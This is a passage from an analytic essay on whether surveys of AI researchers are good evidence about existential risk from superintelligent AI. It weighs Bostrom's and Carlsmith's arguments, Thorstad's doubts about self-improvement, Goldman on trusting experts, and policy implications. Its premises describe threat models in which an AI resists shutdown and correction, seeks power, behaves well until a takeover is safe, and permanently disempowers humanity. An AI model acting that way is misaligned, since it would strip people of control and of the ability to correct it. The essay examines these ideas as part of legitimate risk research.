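Among the 22 people in the follow-up, expectations about capability explained even less of the gap. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. One of the shorter questions was about AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030. If that happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent instead of 0.10. The concerned group's median would be 20 percent if it happened and 24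 percent if it didn't. By their own account, the mathematical results of 2026 should hardly have changed either group's estimate of the danger.

However, speed matters more to the sceptics than this suggests. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. The two groups differed mainly over timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this by 2045. If the sceptics are as wrong about that date as forecasters have been about mathematics, part of the danger they place in later centuries belongs in this one. No one can say how much, because the 30 percent covers many outcomes less severe than extinction,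 and because a faster transition would also change how people respond to it.

Past errors should also make forecasters less sure of P(C | H) itself. If they misjudged mathematics, where there were scores to extrapolate, they could easily be further off about a situation that nobody has seen. The error could be in either direction, but admitting it affects low estimates more than high ones. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38 percent decides that there is one chance in ten that the AI experts' 3 percent is the better figure. The new estimate is

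0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.64 percent,

an increase of more than two thirds. An AI expert who makes the same concession to the superforecasters goes from 3 percent to 2.7.

The chance that someone with a higher estimate is right is a good reason to distrust very small numbers for the risk from superintelligent AI, but the same argument can also support unfounded estimates. Anyone, including Narayanan and Kapoor's forecaster who expects aliens, can push up other people's estimates by naming a frightening figure and asking them to give it a one in ten chance of being right. No one on either side has a record of getting such numbers right, so the weight another person's number deserves depends on the reasons behind it.

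## Whether doubts about surveys weaken the arguments for catastrophe

People warned about intelligent machines long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, cite the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect them to "take control". Bostrom had a poll to rely on when he wrote *Superintelligence*, but he could have left it out and kept nearly all of his argument.

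### Bostrom's argument in five premises

Reduced to its main steps, the argument runs:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist interference.
4. It is hard to specify a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue.
5. If people get the goal wrong, they may have no second chance, because the system could stop them from correcting it.

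If all five are true, building a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe.

Biology and engineering support the first premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. It would therefore be surprising if human intelligence were the highest physically possible.

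Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, illustrates it with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that philosophers in the tradition of Kant have disagreed, because they expect a more rational being to understand morality better and act on it better. Carlsmith doubts this, because a program designed to lose at chess would not begin trying to win if it became more intelligent. But he also notes that Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Most intelligent systems might still end up with decent goals in practice, and the thesis does not estimate how many would.

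On the third premise, Russell argues that a machine with any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it does not fear death, because it could not achieve the objective once it was off. More money, computing power and knowledge would also help with most objectives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fourth premise with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.

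The fifth premise takes the argument from a malfunction to a catastrophe. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A system with the motives in premise 3 would work against the people trying to contain it. If it had also improved itself very quickly, they might have little time to notice the problem.

Bostrom does not rest any of the five premises on a poll. He uses expert opinion chiefly to show that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century. He also writes that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict its date precisely. Dafoe and Russell quote this disclaimer against Etzioni. In their view, the book was influential because it explained why superintelligent AI might do great harm and why people should prepare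 well in advance, and Etzioni's survey about dates did not address that explanation.

They are right about the explanation of harm, but the call to prepare early does depend partly on dates.

Vold and Harris reconstruct the argument in four premises and conclude only that it is "possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity". They deliberately assign no probability. Anyone who claims that catastrophe is likely, or has a 5 percent chance, needs further support, and a survey is one possible source.

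### Undercutting and rebutting

Suppose a neighbour tells you that the bridge into town is closed. If you then learn that she was guessing, you lose your reason to believe her, but the bridge may still be closed. If you instead see cars driving across it, you know that it is open. Philosophers say that the first discovery undercuts your belief, because it removes a reason for holding it, and that the second rebuts it, because it is a reason to think the belief false.

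The main objections to AI surveys all undercut the surveys as evidence. They concern who answered, how the wording affected them, whether they share the same errors, and whether they have any skill at forecasting catastrophe. None concerns how a superintelligent machine would behave. If a critic showed that the AI Impacts sample was badly biased, premises 1 to 5 would be just as plausible as before.

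People can easily overreact when they learn that a survey is worthless. Suppose someone who has read only the arguments puts the chance of catastrophe at 4 percent, then raises it to 6 percent after seeing a survey. If they learn that the survey is worthless, they should go back to 4 percent. Going down to 2 percent would mean treating a bad survey as evidence of safety.

The same rule applies to surveys with reassuring results. Suppose Etzioni had asked his 80 Fellows about the danger, and all of them had said there was none. That would be a good reason to suspect a flaw in the argument, provided they had studied it, but somebody would still have to show which premise is false.

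Russell examines the reasons given by experts who are not worried. Some told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others said that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. A report on AI in 2030 from the AI100 project said that superhuman robots are probably not even possible, but Russell found no argument in it for this claim. These reasons are weak, and the number of experts who accept them doesn't make them stronger.

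Russell is less careful when he explains the AI100 claim. He suspects it comes mainly from "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against attack. Even if he is right about the motive, that only undercuts the experts' opinion and does not show that superhuman AI is possible. In the same article, he objects to the same kind of argument when Etzioni explains worry about AI as a fear of new technology.

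### When expert opinion is the only reason

Objections to surveys matter most when someone offers expert opinion instead of an argument about AI. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) comes close to doing this. It responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It takes no side on whether the danger is real, but argues that leading scientists have warned of it, that people facing a new risk should listen to their experts, and that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

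Their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the rubber seals on the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

The engineers who gave the warning worked for the company that made the seals, and they had predicted the problem six months earlier. Price and Connelly acknowledge that AI researchers are not so closely connected with a technology that nobody has built yet. If researchers have no special ability to foresee an AI catastrophe, this part of the argument is much weaker, and readers have no other reason to accept the premises because Price and Connelly do not defend them.

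The part about ignoring risks is more convincing. Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. If nobody can estimate the danger from AI, then nobody can show that it is below that limit. But the same is true of countless imaginary disasters. We need a reason to treat AI differently from those, and without the experts, that reason would have to be an argument like Bostrom's.

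### Carlsmith's calculation

An argument can also rely on expert judgment when it multiplies probabilities. Carlsmith divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Multiplying the first four gives the 14 percent already mentioned, and the last two bring it down to about 5:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
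| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses surveys only for the first premise, to which he assigns 65 percent based on his own forecast, expert opinion, and research at Open Philanthropy, his employer. He cites the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2066 above 30 or above 50 percent, depending on the question format. They put the chance that all jobs would be automated by the same year at 3 or 10 percent. He calls these views "notably inconsistent" and gives the specific numbers little weight.

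Replacing the 65 percent with 50 and keeping the other figures would give a total of 4.0 percent. Using 10 percent would give 0.8, and using 3 percent would give 0.2. A reader certain that such systems will be possible would get 7.9 percent. The choice of survey question could therefore change Carlsmith's answer about twentyfold. However, the low values are hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026, and that judgment doesn't depend on a survey.

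The other five probabilities are mostly Carlsmith's own judgment, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If every figure in the table were a fifth lower, the total would be 1.3 percent. If every figure were a fifth higher, with the last capped at 100 percent, the total would be 13.5 percent.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises of his argument, his estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood, and that nearly all the people he talks to most about AI risk are worried about it. In May 2022, about a year after releasing his report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

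Listing the premises separately lets critics work out how much they need to dispute. Suppose a critic thinks the total probability is below one in a thousand. If they accept five of Carlsmith's figures, they need a very strong objection to the remaining premise, because they have to put its probability about fifty times lower. For the fifth premise, that would mean 0.8 percent instead of 40. They could also reach one in a thousand with only moderate doubts about all six premises, by giving each a little under one chance in three.

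### Quoting only the surveys one likes

Someone who says the case for catastrophe does not rest on surveys can't fairly quote the alarming ones and ignore the rest. Dafoe and Russell come close to doing so. After explaining that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, they defend his survey of highly cited researchers and call Etzioni's "inferior". They have a fair complaint about Etzioni's question, but they do not mention how few people answered Bostrom's survey, which better supports their position.

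In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44 percent said "to a large extent". Anyone who cites the survey's 5 percent figure to show that experts take the danger seriously should also mention that 55 percent of those asked this question thought misunderstanding explained much of the concern.

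The two results are compatible. A researcher can think that most public fears come from films and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster. The question is also vague about whose concerns and which risks it covers, so the answers do not refute any premise of the arguments for catastrophe.

Critics of the argument also appeal to expert opinion. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, why researchers who believed in the danger would not simply stop all AI research. They suspect that most researchers would reject such measures, and infer that "at some level" these researchers regard extinction as a distant prospect. This guess gets little support from a 2023 survey in which 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. All the respondents had published AI research within the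 previous year, so people evidently do work in a field that they think might end in catastrophe.

### What researchers think of the premises

AI Impacts also asked about some of the premises, which may be more informative than asking about extinction. How hard it is to specify a goal is partly a technical matter, and AI researchers deal with versions of it at work. Grace and colleagues report these answers for 2023:

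| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals | Does Russell's argument, that an advanced AI gives you what you ask for and not what you want, point at an important problem? | 41% "very important", 13% "among the most important problems in the field" |
| Specifying goals | How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? | 36% "harder", 21% "much harder" |
| Rapid self-improvement | If AI does nearly all research, will technological progress become more than ten times faster within five years? | Median "even chance" |
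| Seeking power | Will at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 take actions to attain power? | Median below "even chance" |

The fourth premise has the most support among respondents. Fifty-four percent rated Russell's problem very important or higher, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. A researcher could hold both views and still expect the field to solve the problem in time.

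Respondents were less sure about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the improved AI speeds it up further. The answer "even chance" meant a probability of roughly 40 to 60 percent that the argument for an explosion is broadly correct. Respondents gave lower figures when AI Impacts asked how likely the outcome itself was. Their median estimate of the chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster was 20 percent for two years after HLMI, and rose to 80 percent only for thirty years after. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea substantial credence.

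The answer about power weakens the argument less than it seems to, even though its median was the lowest of the eleven traits. An answer of "unlikely" still allows a probability of up to about 40 percent. Carlsmith, whose argument depends on this trait, gives only a 14 percent chance that AI will seek power in a very damaging way by 2070. A researcher who ticked "unlikely" could be at least as worried as he is, although the survey's trait also covers harmless attempts to gain power.

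Multiplying these medians would not give a valid probability of catastrophe, because AI Impacts did not ask respondents to assume one premise when judging the next, and different people answered different questions. The answers are also open to the same objections as the 5 percent, so someone who rejects that figure because of the response rate should not treat the 54 percent as more reliable.

### Thorstad on rapid self-improvement

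Unlike an objection to a survey, an objection to a premise can count against the conclusion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace until it is far more capable than humans. This idea is not one of the five premises, but it supports the fifth, because people would have little time to correct a system that improved so fast.

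Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, and he cites expert surveys to show that many researchers expect it. He then gives five reasons to doubt that AI would go on to far surpass human intelligence. One is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A third is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only ten times faster.

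His remaining reasons concern hardware. Chips are approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and more computing power does not bring a matching gain in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad argues that Bostrom and others have not given enough evidence for explosive growth. He does not claim to have proved it impossible, so his objection is mostly an undercutting one. It is still much more damaging than an objection to a survey, because it undercuts part of the argument for catastrophe itself.

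Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why harder ideas may not be enough to stop the process. In their basic model, progress feeds on itself in two ways. Better algorithms affect how easy it is to find further improvements, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the research. They measure each effect as the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in its cause. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computing power if

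(effect of algorithms on further research) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

Suppose the three effects are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so progress slows down unless people keep adding resources. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers and the last effect rises to 0.9, the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12, and progress accelerates even though ideas are becoming harder to find at the same rate as before.

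They roughly calculate from real data that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since AI coding agents arrived, and is rising. As of September 2026, they did not think a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but they did not rule one out in the near future. They also expect that shortages of computing power, data or human judgment could weaken the feedback loop, as Thorstad argues in his point about bottlenecks.

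Newer evidence is less favourable to the sceptics. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismissed the intelligence explosion as an idea without empirical support after sixty years, and described AI progress as following smooth trends with no sign of acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. This is real acceleration, but Thorstad objected to the claim that growth will continue through many further cycles, and one doubling does not show that it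 will.

The case for catastrophe may not need growth that extreme. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. Carlsmith puts less emphasis on self-improvement than Bostrom does. Thorstad welcomes such arguments but says their proponents have more to prove, because slow improvement gives rivals and governments time to react, and a less powerful system might be unable to disempower everyone. He points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's demand for more argument is fair, and Carlsmith's 40 percent for the step from great damage to permanent disempowerment is a judgment that still needs more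 support.

### The *Noema* essay on human control

Richards and colleagues criticise premises 3 and 5. They argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips, mines and repairs, so a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve humanity, much as humans have a reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. AI could manage without people only after machines had taken over the whole supply chain, and each major step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

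They also reject the comparison with species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared, because less intelligent species have caused extinctions too. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species. This example weakens a popular analogy, but it isn't reassuring, because the plants caused harm without any hostile intent. Carlsmith also considers the analogy far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

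As long as a superintelligence depended on human workers, sudden extinction would be less likely, because a system that killed everyone would soon run out of electricity. That dependence gives much less protection against permanent disempowerment, which is also an existential catastrophe. People depend on plants but give them no control, and they clear forests when it suits them. A superintelligence could likewise keep the workers it needed alive without leaving them in charge.

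Checkpoints help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system could behave well long after companies deployed it, because an open grab for power would be too risky until its chances improved. Even when the danger is visible, a company that pauses may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Richards and colleagues could reply that governments have restrained dangerous technologies before. That disagreement is as much about institutions as about AI, so a survey of machine-learning researchers would do little to resolve it.

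### What is left if the premises are speculative

Richards and colleagues call the paths by which a superintelligence could cause extinction "speculative" and far beyond current science. If they are right, the case for catastrophic risk might have very little support without the surveys. Vold and Harris concede that existential catastrophes have no precedent, so arguments about them have to be theoretical, and nobody can use observation to check claims about when one might happen. Surveys seemed to offer further support, because thousands of researchers with no stake in Bostrom's theory had apparently found the danger credible.

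A survey cannot make a speculative premise less speculative. Researchers who put the risk at 5 percent are relying on the same arguments as everyone else, on technical experience that bears on some of the premises, or on a hunch. If the premises are weak, the case for catastrophe was already weak when surveys seemed to support it. Some premises are also more speculative than others. There is good evidence for the first, and everyday software already illustrates the fourth when it does what its instructions say instead of what its makers meant. Evidence is hardest to find for the fifth, which concerns a contest with a kind of system nobody has encountered.

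Recent versions of the argument for catastrophic risk make little use of surveys. Swoboda and colleagues restated it in 2025 in five steps: goals are hard to specify, AI will probably adopt goals such as self-preservation, its abilities may grow explosively, it will resist correction, and humans will be unable to regain control. None of these steps cites a survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "point of no return" after which a self-improving system becomes superintelligent within weeks and acts within hours, while people need days to understand what is happening. This argument also rests on speed and ability rather than expert opinion, and Thorstad's objections apply to it directly.

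Mowshowitz's argument starts from METR's measurements, which someone who distrusts every survey of AI researchers could still accept. He infers from them that AI research could become fully self-reinforcing in less than a year, and writes that if this happens so quickly it would be "likely to cause everyone to die".

They would still have to trust some experts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers, so outsiders cannot check the main estimate. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR measured the pace of research, which bears on how soon superintelligence might arrive, but Mowshowitz still needs premises 2 to 5 to conclude that everyone would die.

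## How much weight a survey deserves

Most people who read that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of disaster can't check the arguments about superintelligence themselves. They may lack the time or technical background, or find both sides convincing, so they have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether such a person can ever have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

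### Goldman's tests applied to AI researchers

A layperson can learn something from a debate even if she can't tell which claims are true. If one expert answers every point and the other often leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a practised debater can look better informed than they are. A survey doesn't give her this kind of evidence, because respondents supply a number without their reasons. She would learn more from an exchange between Russell and a capable sceptic than from a survey.

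Expert agreement is the strongest evidence when nearly all the experts agree and have reached their views at least partly independently. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance and 42 percent gave it less, which is far from a consensus.

Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. A paper at a leading conference is good evidence that its author can do machine-learning research, but nobody awards credentials for foreseeing what a superintelligence would do. Goldman separates two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense holds many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out answers to new ones, while an expert in the weak sense only needs to know the evidence and what prominent people think of it. Some AI researchers are experts on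 catastrophic risk in the weak sense, but no one can yet show that any of them are in the strong sense.

To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. AI researchers have reasons both to understate the danger and to exaggerate it. Some could lose their jobs under strict regulation, while talk of a world-changing technology attracts money and attention. Bias is hardest for an outsider to notice when a whole field shares it, because the other experts she might consult have it too.

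Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can judge it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't. No one has a record of this kind for AI catastrophe, and if the worst forecasts came true, there might be nobody left to confirm them.

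AI researchers therefore pass the credentials test on technical questions, but their results on the others are poor or unclear. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman's account and casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgments when experts conflict. But a layperson who reads a survey can move her view part of the way towards the experts' views without deciding which expert is right, and probability theory offers a way to work out how far.

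### How far to move

A survey result is evidence of danger only as far as it is likelier if the risk is substantial than if it is negligible. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the survey = odds before × P(result | substantial) / P(result | negligible).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent probability that the risk is substantial, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a survey would have an 80 percent chance of producing a median of at least 5 percent if the risk were substantial, and a 50 percent chance if it were negligible. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so her new odds are 1.6 to 9, or a probability of about 15 percent. If she instead puts the chance of such a median at 20 percent when the risk is negligible, the ratio is 4 and her probability rises to about 31 percent.

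These figures are illustrative, as are the ones in the table, which shows how much the answer also depends on where a reader starts:

| Probability before the survey | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.6 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

The 15 percent is the probability that the risk is substantial, not the probability of catastrophe. If "substantial" means a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and "negligible" means one in 10,000, the reader's estimate of catastrophe was about 1 percent before the survey. The survey raises it to 1.5 percent with the lower ratio and 3.1 percent with the higher one, so she does not simply adopt the researchers' 5 percent in either case.

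A ratio as high as 4 is hard to defend because it requires that researchers would seldom give a median of 5 percent if the danger were negligible, yet respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave that same median. A ratio of exactly 1 is also hard to defend, because researchers see every day whether AI systems do what their designers intended. If making systems do so were easy, fewer researchers would call it harder than other problems in AI, and they would presumably worry less about losing control.

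Under the same assumptions, a reassuring survey should also change the reader's estimate. If the risk is substantial, a worrying median has an 80 percent chance of appearing and a reassuring one has a 20 percent chance. If the risk is negligible, each has a 50 percent chance. The likelihood ratio for a reassuring result is therefore 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which should lower her probability that the risk is substantial from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

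### Repeated opinions

AI Impacts found a median of 5 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Treating the three rounds as independent evidence would be a mistake, because anyone who knew the 2022 result could have guessed the 2023 result fairly well, whatever the true danger. If each round had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, multiplying the ratios would give about 4.1 and wrongly raise a reader's estimate from 10 percent to 31 percent.

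Goldman gives the general rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint testimony is

Suppose two surveyed experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, such as that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe. Their shared belief should multiply the odds of H by [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]. The first factor is how many times more likely X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether or not H is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's answer adds no further evidence.

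The first factor is what X contributes alone. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether H is true or false, because the second factor is still 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would be less likely to agree with X when X is wrong.

Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. Y may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and accept the conclusion after finding that the objections fail. An AI researcher who accepts Bostrom's argument after trying hard to find a flaw in it therefore adds something to Bostrom's testimony, while one who has absorbed a general unease from colleagues adds very little. The AI Impacts questionnaire asks respondents how much thought they have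 given to the subject, but their answers can only roughly distinguish these two kinds of researcher.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If several nurses go to the same surgeon for their own operations, their choice is evidence that the surgeon is good, even if they know little about surgery that the surgeon doesn't. Researchers who accept Russell's warnings on trust could be in a similar position, because they can judge better than outsiders whether he is usually sound about AI. Their second-hand opinions would then have some value as evidence of Russell's reliability, but a thousand more followers who chose him for the same reasons would hardly strengthen that evidence.

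### Counting an argument twice

Readers who have studied the arguments for catastrophe face another kind of dependence. Suppose a friend tells you that the last train leaves at eleven because she has read the timetable. If you have read the same timetable, her word gives you no further reason to believe it. In probability theory, the timetable screens off her opinion. With S for "the risk is substantial", A for an argument that the reader has fully assessed, and E for the experts' opinion, the corresponding claim is

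P(S | A, E) = P(S | A).

Suppose the reader who started at 10 percent finds Bostrom's premises strong enough to triple her odds, which takes her to 25 percent. She then sees the survey and multiplies her odds by its ratio of 1.6, which takes her to 35 percent. But if the researchers are worried only because of the same premises, she has counted those premises twice and should have stayed at 25 percent. The order makes no difference, because if the survey had moved her before she read the book, her estimate would already reflect some of the book's argument.

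The rule holds only if the reader knows everything relevant that the experts know and can weigh it as well as they can. Your friend's word about the train is useful if you may have misread the timetable, or if she has heard about repairs on the line. Similarly, AI experts may have noticed a gap in the argument that a reader would miss, or know of evidence against a premise that its supporters didn't mention. If several experts have looked for such evidence and found none, that is useful to know even if you have read the whole argument.

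Experts can also know things they can't easily state. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail long before they can say what is wrong with it. Someone who has trained AI models for ten years may have a similar feel for how often a system learns something other than what its developers intended. A summary of the argument would leave this experience out, so the expert's opinion has some value independent of the argument. The experience is mainly relevant to whether goals are hard to specify. It is little help in judging whether people could regain control of a superintelligence, since nobody has practised that.

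How much a survey adds depends on the reader. For readers who can't follow the arguments, expert opinion is a rough substitute. Readers who can follow them should give the survey less weight, and should give most of that weight to answers about technical matters. But readers can wrongly believe they have understood everything, so someone who finds the case for catastrophe laughable should be troubled that so many researchers take it seriously.

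### Grace's two reasons for asking

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace explains why it is worth asking researchers about the future even though their answers are probably not reliable forecasts. One of her two reasons is that the survey refutes the reassuring belief that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She thinks this makes a case for investigating the danger seriously.

This argument is sound, and it holds despite most of the doubts about who answered and how well they forecast. However, refuting the belief that experts are confident only removes a reason for calm. Someone who never relied on that supposed confidence should change their view much less on learning that experts lack it.

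Grace's second reason is that every AI policy already rests on a guess about benefits and harms. She argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Grace is right that declining to estimate a risk doesn't remove it from the decision. A minister who says the probability is unknowable and then lets development continue has acted as if it were low enough to accept. But comparing the survey only with a private hunch makes it look a little better than it should, because the minister could also hold hearings at which experts have to defend their reasons, or pay for tests of what current systems do. Grace would probably agree, since she wants the survey to prompt more dedicated analysis.

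### Limits that a government has to justify

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of catastrophe. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to private decision-makers using them if they find them useful. They hold that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster must be able to explain it first. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' average answers.

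This requirement matters most when a policy places a heavy burden on particular people. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for example, much of the burden would fall on small companies and academics who depend on models they can download and modify. Telling them that the median researcher said 5 percent is a poor justification, because they can't examine that estimate and most of the researchers can't explain how they arrived at theirs.

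This argument is persuasive as a limit on what surveys can justify, but less so as a case against restrictions, because a government could defend a restriction without citing any survey. It could say that developers don't know how to give a very capable system safe goals, that such a system would have reasons to resist correction, and that a mistake might be irreversible. The public can examine and dispute each of those claims. Some reasonable people will reject them, but that is true of the grounds for many laws, and a state that waited for all reasonable people to agree could do very little about anything new.

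A critic could also use the principle against the developers. If a company builds something that might kill everyone, it imposes a risk on billions of people who haven't agreed to it or heard a justification they could accept. Many countries require drug companies to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before selling it. No probability estimate would settle whether AI companies should have to meet the same requirement, because that is a question about fairness and liberty.

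### Policies that suit several estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. A simple calculation shows why this is attractive. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of the danger that a policy removes, and *K* what the policy costs after subtracting its other benefits. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the policy is worthwhile if

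*p* × *r* × *L* > *K*.

Here are three invented policies, each of which removes a tenth of the danger:

| Policy | Net cost | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for itself in other ways | 0 | 0% |
| Fairly cheap | one 10,000th of the loss | 0.1% |
| Expensive | one 500th of the loss | 2% |

A government would make the same decision on the first two policies whether it believed the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk at 0.38 percent, or the AI experts, who put it at 3 percent. Only the decision on the third depends on which group is right, and nobody knows that.

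The table also shows a weakness in the recommendation. If a policy has to help even when the risk is negligible, only the first policy in the table qualifies. The second does not, although it would be worthwhile at either group's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are strict because they distrust calculations of this kind when the possible loss is enormous. If eight billion lives are at stake, a 1 percent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01 percent risk to 800,000, so an estimate with no method behind it can seem to justify almost anything. That is a good reason to distrust policies that depend on a precise or very high estimate, but the second policy does not depend on either.

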